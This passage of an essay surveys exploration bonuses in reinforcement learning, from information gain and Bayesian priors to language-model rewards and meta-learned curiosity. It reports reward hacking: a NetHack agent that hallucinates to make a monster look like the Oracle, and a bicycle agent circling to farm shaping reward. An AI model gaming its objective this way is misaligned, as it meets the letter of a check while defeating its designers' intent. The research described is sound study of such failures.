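An agent rewarded for surprisal watches the static forever. An agent rewarded for information gain also starts with the static, because it has to learn a separate probability for each pixel. It gains 28 bits from the first screen, whereas the whole corridor contains only 10. After about seventy screens, the gain falls below the 1 bit available from a new room, and the agent has reason to leave. By then it has learned a lot of useless facts about pixels. As *BAMDP Shaping* notes, watching the television does not increase the value of the agent's information.

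The 28 bits also depend on what the agent believed beforehand. If its only model had been that all values of a pixel are equally likely, it would have gained 0 bits from the first screen.

Empowerment gives the agent a reason to walk to the end of the corridor, since it is 1 bit in each of the ten rooms. This incentive would exist even without a prize, and it would not fade once the agent knew the way. An agent with an accurate model would also avoid the severe hatch, because a failure there would leave it with no control. But the agent must know where its actions lead before it can calculate empowerment, so empowerment is of little help at the start.

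### Does the bonus fade in practice?

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that the information-gain bonus goes to zero as the agent collects data. The proof assumes that the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action plus random noise, and that the agent's prior does not exclude the true function. As the bonus fades, the values the agent maximises approach those under the task reward alone. A bonus based on prediction error is not guaranteed to go to zero when the environment is random.

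The bonus can fade very slowly. For one standard kind of model, the paper gives a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions the model covers, and α is higher for smoother functions. When α is 2, reducing the bonus by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as much data in two dimensions and ten million times as much in ten. These figures apply when the agent does not actively choose its data, and choosing well may improve them.

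The researchers also tested the bonus on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In one version, they made the car's movements noisier at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. They collected data by driving the car at random, then trained an ensemble of networks to predict its movements. The expected information gain fell towards zero at much the same pace whether the noise varied or was constant. Prediction error and the entropy of the predictions levelled off well above zero.

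The researchers then let agents plan up to 100 steps ahead in the learned model. With information gain as the bonus, the agent reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs with varying noise and 17 of 20 with constant noise. With entropy as the bonus, it did so in only 8 and 10 runs, respectively. This is good evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, at least in a small problem. But with constant noise, an agent that received the information-gain bonus without planning ahead never reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

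### What it costs and where the estimates go wrong

To calculate information gain exactly, the agent must update its probabilities for all possible environments after every step, which takes too much computation for a large neural network. Gaussian processes, a statistical method with well-founded uncertainty estimates, allow exact updates in smaller problems, but doubling the data multiplies the main computation by eight. The agent also needs a separate process for each number it predicts. Ensembles need less computation, and in a chain of 50 states they did only slightly worse than approximate Gaussian processes. The paper concludes that the extra computation is worthwhile when data from the environment are hard to collect, and that simpler bonuses may suffice when data are easy to collect.

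An ensemble's disagreement can also be a poor measure of how much the agent has left to learn. All the networks train on the same data and may give the same wrong answer for a place the agent has never visited. The disagreement is then zero, so the agent has no incentive to go there. If none of the networks can represent the environment, they may continue to disagree however much data they have, and the agent keeps exploring something it cannot learn. The proof covers neither case, since it assumes that the agent's beliefs include the truth and that its updates are exact.

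*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tries to estimate the irreducible randomness directly, so that the agent can discount it. This avoids representing every plausible environment, but the agent has to tell noise from a pattern it has not yet learned. A complicated machine and a broken one may look equally random at first. If the agent takes the complicated machine's behavior for noise, it will stop investigating too early and may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

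Even a perfect estimate of reducible uncertainty would not keep the agent away from the severe hatch, because the first try there offers the same 0.28 bits as the first try at the mild one. An agent that planned ahead could compare this gain with everything a failure would stop it from learning, but only if one of its models already included the possibility that failure is final. The agent cannot learn of that possibility from its own tries at the hatch.

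## The view that the designer must supply prior knowledge

An agent will avoid the severe hatch only if it suspects from the start that a failure there is final. Bayesians, who describe an agent's beliefs as probabilities that it updates after each observation, think exploration in general depends on such prior beliefs. On their view, the right bonus for an action is its value of information, which is how much its result is expected to raise later reward by allowing better choices. The agent can calculate this only from its prior. A good bonus therefore always depends on somebody's knowledge of what is worth trying, whether or not the designer wrote it down.

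### One trial under two priors

Suppose an agent knows that one slot machine pays 0.5 on average. A second machine pays either 1 or nothing, with unknown odds. If the agent has a uniform prior, meaning it considers every probability of winning between 0 and 1 equally plausible, it expects 0.5 from the second machine too.

Under this prior, an agent that has seen s wins and f losses expects to win next time with probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). A single trial will therefore move its estimate to 2/3 after a win or 1/3 after a loss. After a win it stays with the second machine, and after a loss it goes back to the first. Before the trial, the expected reward of each later pull is

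1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12,

compared with 1/2 without the trial. The gain is 1/12 per pull, or about 8.3 over a hundred later pulls.

Now suppose the agent starts with a Beta(50,50) prior, the beliefs it would have after 49 wins and 49 losses. The designer might choose this prior because they know that the manufacturer sets nearly all its machines to pay about half the time. The agent still expects 1/2 from the second machine, but a win raises its estimate only to 51/101. The gain is about 0.0025 per pull, or 0.25 over a hundred. The bonus for the same pull should therefore be 34 times as large under the first prior as under the second. A bonus that depends only on how often the agent has pulled the machine would be the same in both cases.

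The agent also has to evaluate whole plans, because the value of a single trial can be misleading. An agent that starts with the beliefs it would have after two losses expects to win a quarter of the time. One win would raise its estimate to 2/5, which is still below 1/2, so no single result would change its choice and one trial is worth nothing. But three wins in a row, to which it assigns probability 1/20, would raise the estimate to 4/7. If more than 77 pulls would remain after those three wins, playing until the first loss and staying with the machine after three wins has a higher expected return than never trying it.

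### The Gittins index and planning over beliefs

The statistician John Gittins solved this problem in the 1970s for independent machines with discounted rewards. His index for an uncertain machine is the reward per pull that a fully known machine would have to offer to be equally attractive, if the agent can switch to the known machine at any time. Always pulling the machine with the highest index maximizes expected return. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the index is about 0.70 under the uniform prior and 0.51 under the Beta(50,50) prior. Since the agent expects 0.5 from the machine in both cases, the exact exploration bonuses are about 0.20 and 0.01.

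The index also depends on how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the index to about 0.87 under the uniform prior, because the later rewards from a discovery count for more.

Gittins's result requires that pulling one machine changes nothing about the others. That condition fails in the corridor behind Door A, where a choice in the first room determines whether the agent reaches the second. The general solution is to treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state, so that an action both moves the agent through the environment and changes what it believes. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied this double role in 1960 under the name dual control, and reinforcement learning researchers call the enlarged problem a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. An agent that solves it explores exactly as much as its prior justifies by maximising the task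 reward alone, without needing an exploration bonus.

In the three-door example, suppose the agent knows the layout and the odds at the mild hatch, but not which choices are right in the corridor. It will fail five times on average before reaching the prize, and will then earn 1 per attempt instead of the hatch's 0.5. Learning the way is therefore worthwhile if more than ten attempts remain. If the agent thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the prize exists, more than 64 attempts must remain. The static has no value of information, because no pattern on the screen would change the agent's choice of door.

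The decision whether to try the severe hatch depends even more on the prior. Suppose an agent knows the corridor, has 1,000 attempts left and puts the chance that a failure is final at 1 in 100. It then expects to lose about ten future prizes if it fails. If its prior rules out a final failure, it believes it can lose no more than the one prize it gives up by trying the hatch.

Planning over beliefs is rarely practical. Even three machines with two outcomes each have about 97 million possible records of wins and losses after a hundred pulls, and a planner has to consider all of them. Bayesians can therefore still use bonuses as quick estimates of the value of information, which is too hard to calculate exactly.

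### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is another shortcut that uses a prior but no bonus. The agent draws one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it, and updates its beliefs with the results. In the corridor, the agent draws a guess about the right choice in every room, follows it for a whole attempt, and corrects one room after each failure.

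The method is easy to run whenever the agent can sample from its beliefs, but it ignores the value of information. Under either of the two priors above, the agent samples a winning probability above 1/2 for the second machine half the time. It therefore tries that machine equally often under both, although a trial is worth 34 times as much under one as under the other. It would do the same on its last pull, when it could no longer use what it learned. If the agent thinks an untried hatch is probably harmless and rewarding, it usually samples an environment in which this is true and goes through without weighing the small chance of ruin.

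### What a wrong prior can do

The usual objection is that an agent with a bad prior, even an ordinarily pessimistic one, may never collect the evidence that would correct it. For the agent that expected to win a quarter of the time, the Gittins index at γ = 0.9 is about 0.38, which is below 0.5, so it always pulls the machine that pays 0.5. If the other machine wins every time, the agent loses half a point per pull forever without finding out. With γ = 0.99, it would try the other machine.

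A Bayesian can answer that this agent is behaving correctly. Its prior gives only a one in eight chance that the machine wins more than half the time, and if the designer got that figure from experience with similar machines, leaving them all alone is the best policy on average. The objection therefore applies only if the prior is wrong, not just pessimistic. A designer who knows little about the environment might hope to avoid a wrong prior by choosing one that excludes no possibility.

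Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that whether an agent with a universal prior explores can still depend on a choice made by its designer. They study AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent, which plans perfectly with a universal prior, meaning one that assigns some probability to every environment a computer program could simulate. The standard version assigns more probability to environments with shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language, which the designer has to choose. That choice changes the number of errors in pure prediction only by a limited amount, but it can decide whether an acting agent explores at all.

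The proof constructs a prior for any policy that a computer can carry out, such as always choosing the mild hatch. It scales rewards so that values lie between 0 and 1, then adds an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary ones while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this zero-reward state hell. They mix the new environment with the original prior, giving it a weight of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that any departure leads to hell, so it expects less than 0.01 from departing. It stays with the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it.

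Experience does not weaken this belief, because the hell environment and the ordinary ones predict the same observations for an agent that obeys, so their relative probabilities never change. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. Such a prior can keep an agent playing any slot machine that pays something, or in any loop of states with some reward. In a task where the agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only one in three right, which is worse than guessing.

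Leike and Hutter call these priors unnatural, and nobody would choose one on purpose, but they are hard to exclude by a general rule. Requiring a programming language that is easy to translate to and from some standard language would do little to exclude them. With ε at 0.01, a program in the ordinary language needs only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one, and translating the other way takes little more than a description of the policy. The designer would also still have to choose the standard language.

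However, a Bayesian agent's policy does approach the best one if the agent can always get back to every state and looks further and further ahead as it gets older. Designers of confidence-bound bonuses relied on a similar assumption, that mistakes are reversible.

As a remedy, Leike and Hutter discuss adding exploration that the prior alone would not justify. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent, defined in 2013, does this. Its value, averaged over time, approaches the best available whatever the programming language. But it must take actions it believes are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. The guarantee also has the same gap as Strehl and Littman's, because an agent could meet it by falling into a trap.

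Posterior sampling has the same strength and weakness. The pessimistic agent would draw a probability above 1/2 for the second machine one time in eight, so it would soon try that machine, which always wins. An agent with the dogmatic prior would draw an environment without hell about once in a hundred times and might then break the rule. Acting on such an unlikely belief near the severe hatch could permanently end the agent's learning.

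Under both the dogmatic prior and the prior that protects it from the severe hatch, an agent believes in an irreversible disaster it has never seen. It can test either belief only by risking the disaster. A designer who wants the agent to ignore the first belief and heed the second has to know which disaster is real, and no exploration bonus can provide that knowledge.

### Borrowing a prior from a language model

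The designer may not need to have this knowledge herself. People have written a great deal about which things are useful and which are dangerous, and language models learn from what they have written. Since 2023, several groups have used these models to decide what an agent should explore.

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to suggest goals to an agent. The agent plays *Crafter*, a simple two-dimensional version of *Minecraft* in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. At each step, the model suggests goals based on a list of possible verbs and a description of what the agent can see. A second network compares each suggestion with a caption of what the agent has just done. If the two are similar enough, the agent receives a reward equal to their similarity, but only once per attempt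 for each goal.

The researchers added useless actions to the game, such as eating a zombie, to see whether the model would steer the agent away from them. About 65 per cent of the model's suggestions were sensible and possible, 16 per cent went against common sense and 14 per cent did not fit the situation. With no reward from the game, the agent learned to unlock about six of the game's achievements per attempt. Agents rewarded for novelty, including one that used random network distillation, unlocked fewer than three, while a separate agent rewarded for exactly the right goals unlocked nine.

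In a second test, the agent had to tidy a simulated house, and the model judged whether each object belonged in each place. It recognised at least 87 per cent of the wrong places in all four rooms, but its accuracy on the right places ranged from 50 to 88 per cent. Before any training on the real task, the agent did much better in the two rooms where the model was most accurate. A Bayesian would expect this, since a bonus based on prior knowledge should be about as good as that knowledge.

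Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a model to compare events instead of suggesting goals. They worked with *NetHack*, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters, which displays short messages such as "The door opens." A language model, Llama 2, read pairs of messages from earlier games and chose the one it preferred, or neither. The researchers then trained a reward function r so that the probability of preferring message a to message b was

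e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

A difference of 1 between two rewards corresponds to a preference of about 73 per cent for the message with the higher reward. During play, a message earned a smaller reward each time it reappeared in the same attempt, and messages with a low score earned nothing.

Agents trained on this reward alone got higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. In tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, they made significant progress, while agents with the task reward alone, or with random network distillation added, never succeeded. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the reward works well because it anticipates what comes next, which makes it closer to an estimate of value than to a measure of surprise. For example, it rewards the agent for opening a door, because doors usually lead somewhere, whereas a novelty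 bonus rewards the agent for seeing the new room.

The designers did supply some knowledge through the usual prompt, which mentioned a few things that matter in *NetHack*, such as killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the dungeon. The agent still did well without these hints, but adding a single sentence of them improved its score significantly. The method also needed a large collection of earlier games. The system in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) needed no such collection because it learned its reward function while the agent played, and its *NetHack* agents matched the best results on several tasks with rare rewards.

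### Choosing tasks by how interesting they look

Researchers can also use a language model to choose what an agent practises. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI* that an agent rewarded for learning progress, meaning its improvement on tasks, could keep improving forever at putting cutlery into slightly different arrangements. To prevent this, they weighted each task by the agent's recent progress on it. They then used a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent could already do, and multiplied the weight of every boring task by 0.001.

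They tested this in *Crafter*, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 repetitive ones such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could not do. They also used *BabyAI*, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and *AI2-THOR*, a simulated kitchen in which the model invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median over ten runs of the number of tasks the agent learned.

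| Environment | Progress and interestingness | Progress alone | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crafter* | 82 | 55 | 4 |
| *BabyAI* | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| *AI2-THOR* | 13 | 2 | 0 |

The *Crafter* result is impressive because the agent learned more tasks, including boring ones, while practising mostly the interesting ones. But the researchers had decided in advance that repetition was boring and had asked the model for skills that were interestingly different, so the test mainly measures whether the model's choices match a fairly obvious judgement. In the kitchen, the other two methods drew on random tasks that were often too hard, so some of the model's advantage probably came from proposing easier tasks, whether or not they were more interesting.

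Later systems give the model more to do. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model writes the code for new tasks, then checks whether each one is interesting compared with the most similar tasks in an archive. *SENSEI* (2025) has a model compare images, so it needs no captions. Its agent tries to reach states that the model rates as interesting, and from there explores whatever it is most uncertain about. In two environments, *SENSEI* collected more reward than Plan2Explore, a leading method that uses uncertainty alone.

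Other researchers have a language model write the reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the model reads a description of the environment and writes a reward function as a short program. Automatic checks test for signs of failure after a brief training run, and the model can revise its program up to three times. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), earlier searches through reward programs needed many evaluations, and language models can now guide the search using task descriptions, the environment's code and written feedback. Revising the reward lets the designer correct a bad prior with evidence from training, which an agent with a fixed reward cannot do.

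### Where the borrowed knowledge runs out

A language model may also be wrong about what is worth trying. In *Crafter*, the model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which is one of the game's achievements. Du and colleagues point out that such an omission can permanently prevent an agent from learning an important skill. The omission acts like a pessimistic prior, because the agent has no incentive to collect the evidence that would correct it.

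Small changes in the designer's wording can also change the prior. Klissarov and colleagues gave their agent the task of finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With their reward added to the task reward, the agent succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, where no earlier agent had made progress without human demonstrations. But it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a monster called a yellow mold, eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations, and wait peacefully beside another monster until that monster looked like the Oracle. The game's program counted this as success. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle.

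A deeper objection is that a model trained on human writing will reward only what people already find interesting, but the most valuable exploration may be something nobody has thought of. The hallucination trick counts somewhat against this. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, notes that earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had not found the trick. An agent rewarded for familiar achievements, such as surviving and killing monsters, can evidently reach unfamiliar situations. But this discovery was a way of cheating, and the model had not recognised its value in advance.

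Mathematics allows a more direct test of such a judge's knowledge. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) had a language model with 32 billion parameters rate the significance of theorems in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. He compared its ratings with three signs of human interest: whether contributors had marked a theorem as a main result, whether it was on a curated list, and whether it had a name. He also tried to predict these signs from measurable features, such as the lengths of the statement and the proof. He scored each method by the probability that it ranked a theorem people had singled out above one they had not, so 0.5 is chance.

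| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, seeing only the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Measurable features | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

When the model could also see the proof, it did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this advantage to the model's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. This partly supports the objection, because a new theorem is not in the canon yet. But the features predict human choices well without that knowledge, and adding how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions. Much of what mathematicians find interesting is therefore visible in a new result as soon as someone proves it. The study can't show whether a model would recognise a valuable theorem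 that mathematicians themselves overlook, because it measures success by their choices.

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once an agent optimises against it, and propose correcting it with further human judgements. This would help only when people can recognise a good discovery after seeing it. It would also require some of the human effort that the language model was supposed to save.

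Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty bonus such as random network distillation to the model's reward, and *SENSEI* already combines interestingness with uncertainty. An agent with both rewards would have a reason to make the wooden pickaxe even if the model never suggested it, but it would also have a reason to eat the zombie. The designer therefore still has to decide how to weight the two rewards.

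## The view that rewards should be selected by their results

A designer who doesn't know how to weight two rewards can train agents with many weightings and keep the one whose agents do best. She can choose the exploration bonus itself the same way. She needs a score for judging agents and environments to try them in, but she doesn't need to decide beforehand which exploration is good.

### The optimal reward problem

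Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate two things that designers usually treat as one. The score F measures how well an agent did over its whole life, as the designer sees it. The reward r is what the agent learns from. The optimal reward is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is the history of everything an agent observes and does while learning from r. The expectation E averages over environments drawn from a distribution that the designer chooses, and over chance within each environment. There are two searches, one inside the other. Each agent searches for a good policy in its own environment, and the designer searches for a reward that makes such agents score well on average. If the score itself is one of the candidate rewards, the best candidate does at least as well as the score.

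Suppose a designer tries three rewards, for a thousand attempts each, on the three-door example with the mild hatch. With the task reward alone, the agent usually settles on the hatch and earns about 500. With a large prediction-error bonus, it watches the static and earns nothing. With a small bonus for new rooms, it learns the corridor and earns nearly 1,000. The designer keeps the third reward without having to understand why it worked.

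The idea comes from evolution. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Babies explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Singh, Lewis and colleagues infer in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself because it helped animals reproduce.

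### What the searches chose to reward

The first experiment took place on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The score was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to the score, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best score-based reward penalised thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Some other rewards made water so attractive that the agents did not eat often enough.

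In the second experiment, the food was in closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at the next step. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, so nothing it did then could raise its score. The best of about 54,000 rewards gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore practised opening the empty boxes, and had already learned to open them when the food arrived.

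The third experiment, from the later paper, is the closest to exploration. A simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares made up of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The score is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The candidate rewards combined eating with a recency term,

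reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action repeated at once earns a recency term of 0, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9.

A bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, while one that moved at random ate 60.5. The first bird plans with a model that predicts food where it has found food before, but the next worm never appears in the same place, so a bird that waits there never eats again. The best reward had a = 0.147 and b = 0.989, and birds given this reward ate 408.7 worms on average. Although rewards were scored only by the number of worms eaten, the best one mostly rewarded the bird for doing what it had not done recently.

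This bonus never fades, which suits the bird because the worm keeps moving and it has to search all its life.

### Why a reward other than the score can help

An agent can score higher by pursuing something other than the score. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the agent's limitations. They let the bird see the worm from anywhere but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst position, it had to look eight steps ahead to find a plan that ended in eating.

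A bird that plans three steps ahead but is six steps from the worm sees no reward in any of its plans, so it picks one at random. The recency term rewards it for going somewhere it has not been lately, which eventually brings the worm within planning range. The selected reward helped at intermediate planning depths, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. It made no difference to a bird that could not plan, or to one that could plan eight or more steps ahead.

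The right bonus therefore depends on the learner as well as the environment. This fits the Bayesian result that an agent that can plan perfectly over its beliefs needs no bonus. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent never gains from a reward that differs from the score, but every practical agent has limits. When they hid the worm again and ran much longer lifetimes, the bird with the selected reward ate 65 per cent as often as an agent that kept track of where the worm could be.

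A standard textbook by Sutton and Barto warns designers not to use the reward to tell an agent how to reach its goal. Singh and colleagues agree when designers guess a reward by hand, since agents often learn to collect such rewards without reaching the goal. But they argue that a search can find rewards that contain useful knowledge, because it keeps only those that raise the score.

### Learning the reward by gradient

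Trying every candidate is impossible when the reward is a neural network with many thousands of weights. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adjust the network while the agent learns. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts for a while with its current policy.
2. It changes its policy to earn more of the task reward plus the learned bonus.
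3. The program changes the bonus in whatever direction would have made step 2 produce a policy with more task reward.

The third step uses the chain rule of calculus. If θ′ stands for the new policy's weights and η for the bonus's weights, then

effect of η on the task reward = effect of θ′ on the task reward × effect of η on θ′.

For example, if an agent tends to score well after jumping, a larger bonus for jumping would have made it jump more and score higher, so the program raises that bonus.

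The researchers tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps on each. Agents with the learned bonus did better than agents without it in all 15 games, and by more than 10 per cent in nine. They also beat agents that received a small constant reward for staying alive in 13 games. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers tried 24 settings of the new method on each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings. The researchers also tested the method on five simulated robots that received their task reward only every 20 steps, using the same settings for all five. The bonus improved performance on four and reduced it on the fifth, a four-legged "ant".

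These tests provide little evidence about hard exploration, because the researchers chose games in which the ordinary agent already performed well. In the corridor behind Door A, the method has the same problem as an agent without a bonus, because the first factor in the formula is zero until the agent reaches the prize. A search over separate candidates needs only one of them to lead an agent to the prize.

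Another approach is to learn the reward over many lifetimes. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) start each lifetime with a new task and a new random policy, and carry over only the reward network. The network receives the agent's whole history, so the reward can depend on where the agent went in earlier attempts. Tracing a reward's effect through thousands of policy changes would take too much computation, so the researchers trace it through a limited number and train another network to estimate the score the agent will earn in the rest of its lifetime.

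In one of their test environments, an invisible goal stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 attempts and moves before the next lifetime. A good reward has to send the agent to places it has not visited until it finds the goal, and then back to the goal on later attempts. The researchers report that rewards for visiting new states can emerge in this way without anyone designing them. The learned rewards also worked for different kinds of agents and when actions had different effects, whereas policies copied from one agent to another did not transfer well. A reward specifies what to look for, and a new agent can learn for itself how to reach it.

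### Searching over programs

A learned network is hard to interpret and may not fit an agent with different inputs. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) instead searched over short programs, each made of up to seven building blocks such as neural networks, memory buffers and measures of distance. Random network distillation and several other published bonuses can be built from the same kinds of blocks.

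Removing duplicates and programs that could not work left about 52,000 candidates. The researchers used a simple statistical model to predict a program's performance from its parts, tried the most promising half, and stopped weak candidates early. The search used 32 graphics processors for ten hours. Only about 0.5 per cent of programs were clearly better than the rest.

The best program had five building blocks and was new as far as the researchers knew. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that follows the action. The bonus is large when the network's prediction for the new state differs greatly from its prediction for the previous one. This rewards the agent for moving between situations in which it tends to act differently. At Door B, an agent that only watches does the same thing whatever the screen shows, so the network should learn to predict the same action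 for every pattern and the bonus should fade.

In a second search, the researchers looked for a formula to combine the bonus i with the task reward r. The best of 2,500 candidates was approximately

i² + (1 − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r,

where t is the agent's age and T the length of its life. The agent starts by pursuing mostly the bonus and ends by pursuing mostly the task.

The search for bonuses used a single environment, a small room shown as an image. The researchers then tested the programs on tasks with quite different inputs and actions. In more than 90 per cent of cases, programs that did well in the room also did well at landing a simulated spacecraft and swinging up a two-part pendulum. On two simulated robots, the 16 best programs did about as well as three bonuses designed by people, and much better than constant or random bonuses.

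### Discovering the whole learning rule

A designer can also select the learning rule itself by its results. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Oh and colleagues, describes a program that finds both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. They trained the program only on toy environments, yet the resulting rule achieved non-trivial scores on Atari games.

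Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. A reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), explains that a separate network sets the targets towards which an agent adjusts its policy and predictions. One discovered rule, Disco57, outperformed earlier rules designed by people on Atari, with an average score of 13.86 after excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results. It also worked on ProcGen and *Crafter*, two benchmarks not used to discover it.

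This is impressive evidence that selection can produce general learning methods. It is weaker evidence about exploration, because an agent can score highly either by exploring better or by learning more from the same experience. Oh and colleagues expect that automated methods may lead the design of learning algorithms as data and computing power grow.

### What the designer still supplies

The designers in these experiments did not have to know which actions would be useful, but they still relied on their own beliefs about exploration. Singh and colleagues included the recency term because they expected systematic exploration to help the bird, and the search only set the term's weight. Alet and colleagues scored the programs in their first search by the number of different squares an agent visited, so they had already decided that covering the room was good exploration, and the search found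 programs that did it. They learned only from later tests that this choice also suited tasks with their own rewards.

The choice of environments acts much like a Bayesian prior. A designer who selects rewards by their results in a thousand random mazes assumes that the real task resembles those mazes. But she can generate a maze without solving it, so choosing environments is often easier than saying which exploration will be valuable. She needs practice environments where exploration helps for roughly the same reasons as in the real task.

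Selection also takes a lot of experience and computing time, because the designer can judge a reward only after an agent has learned from it. Testing 54,000 rewards for 10,000 steps in each of 200 versions of the box environment takes 108 billion steps, which would take a real robot about 3,400 years at one step a second. Alet and colleagues estimate that testing all their programs in the most demanding environments would have taken decades of computing time, but they argue that one search can benefit many later agents. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares discovery methods by training time and the amount of experience they need, as well as by performance.

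Markets also select by results, and Mises thought that profit and loss move capital towards better judges. Both kinds of selection can reward luck. An agent that goes through the mild hatch a thousand times has about a 1 in 300 chance of earning more than one that learns the corridor. If a designer tested 54,000 rewards once each, and all of them led to the hatch, about 180 would look better than the reward that led to the prize. She can remove nearly all of this luck by averaging each reward's results over 200 lifetimes, as Singh and colleagues did. An investor cannot do the same because he sees each manager's career only once, and he loses capital when ventures fail.

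### Environments unlike the ones used for selection

A selected reward can work in a new but related environment. Sorg and colleagues selected one reward for a grid with a dark room, where the bird could not tell two squares apart, and another for a grid with a strong fan that blew it away from the worm. Both rewards penalised the bird for entering places that its model predicted badly. The table gives the number of worms eaten per thousand steps.

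| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Eating alone | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Selected for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Selected for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Best agent for comparison | 90.3 | 82.6 |

The two grids differ in what confuses the bird, but in both it does best to walk round the confusing square. When environments differ in a way that matters more, a designer who selects rewards by their results in one can't tell that they will fail in another. Suppose she selects rewards using only mild hatches. If a reward makes the agent try every door once, the agent loses half a point at the hatch, out of nearly 1,000, so she has little reason to reject that reward. With the severe hatch, that single try ends the agent's life 99 times in 100.

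The designer could include severe hatches in the environments she uses to select the reward. Although an agent cannot learn from its own fatal mistake, a designer can watch simulated agents fail and choose a reward that keeps later agents away from the hatches. But she has to think of including them, and include them often enough. If one environment in a thousand has a severe hatch, a random sample of 200 environments will contain none about 82 per cent of the time.

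A reward that never fades can also keep misleading an agent that has nothing left to discover. Suppose the bird moves to a grid where each new worm appears immediately in the same place as the last. The bird could eat at every step, but under the selected reward it would receive only 0.147 a step for doing so, compared with about 0.89 a step for repeating a round trip of ten different moves. More experience would not correct this, because wandering is the better policy under that reward.

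## The view that a bonus need only leave the goal unchanged

The bird that keeps wandering when it has nothing left to find has learned its reward correctly, because the reward makes wandering the best policy. Some researchers therefore argue that a designer who cannot specify a good bonus can at least choose one that leaves the best policy unchanged. A bad bonus may then waste the agent's time, but it does not permanently change the agent's goal.

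### The bicycle that rode in circles

The standard warning comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

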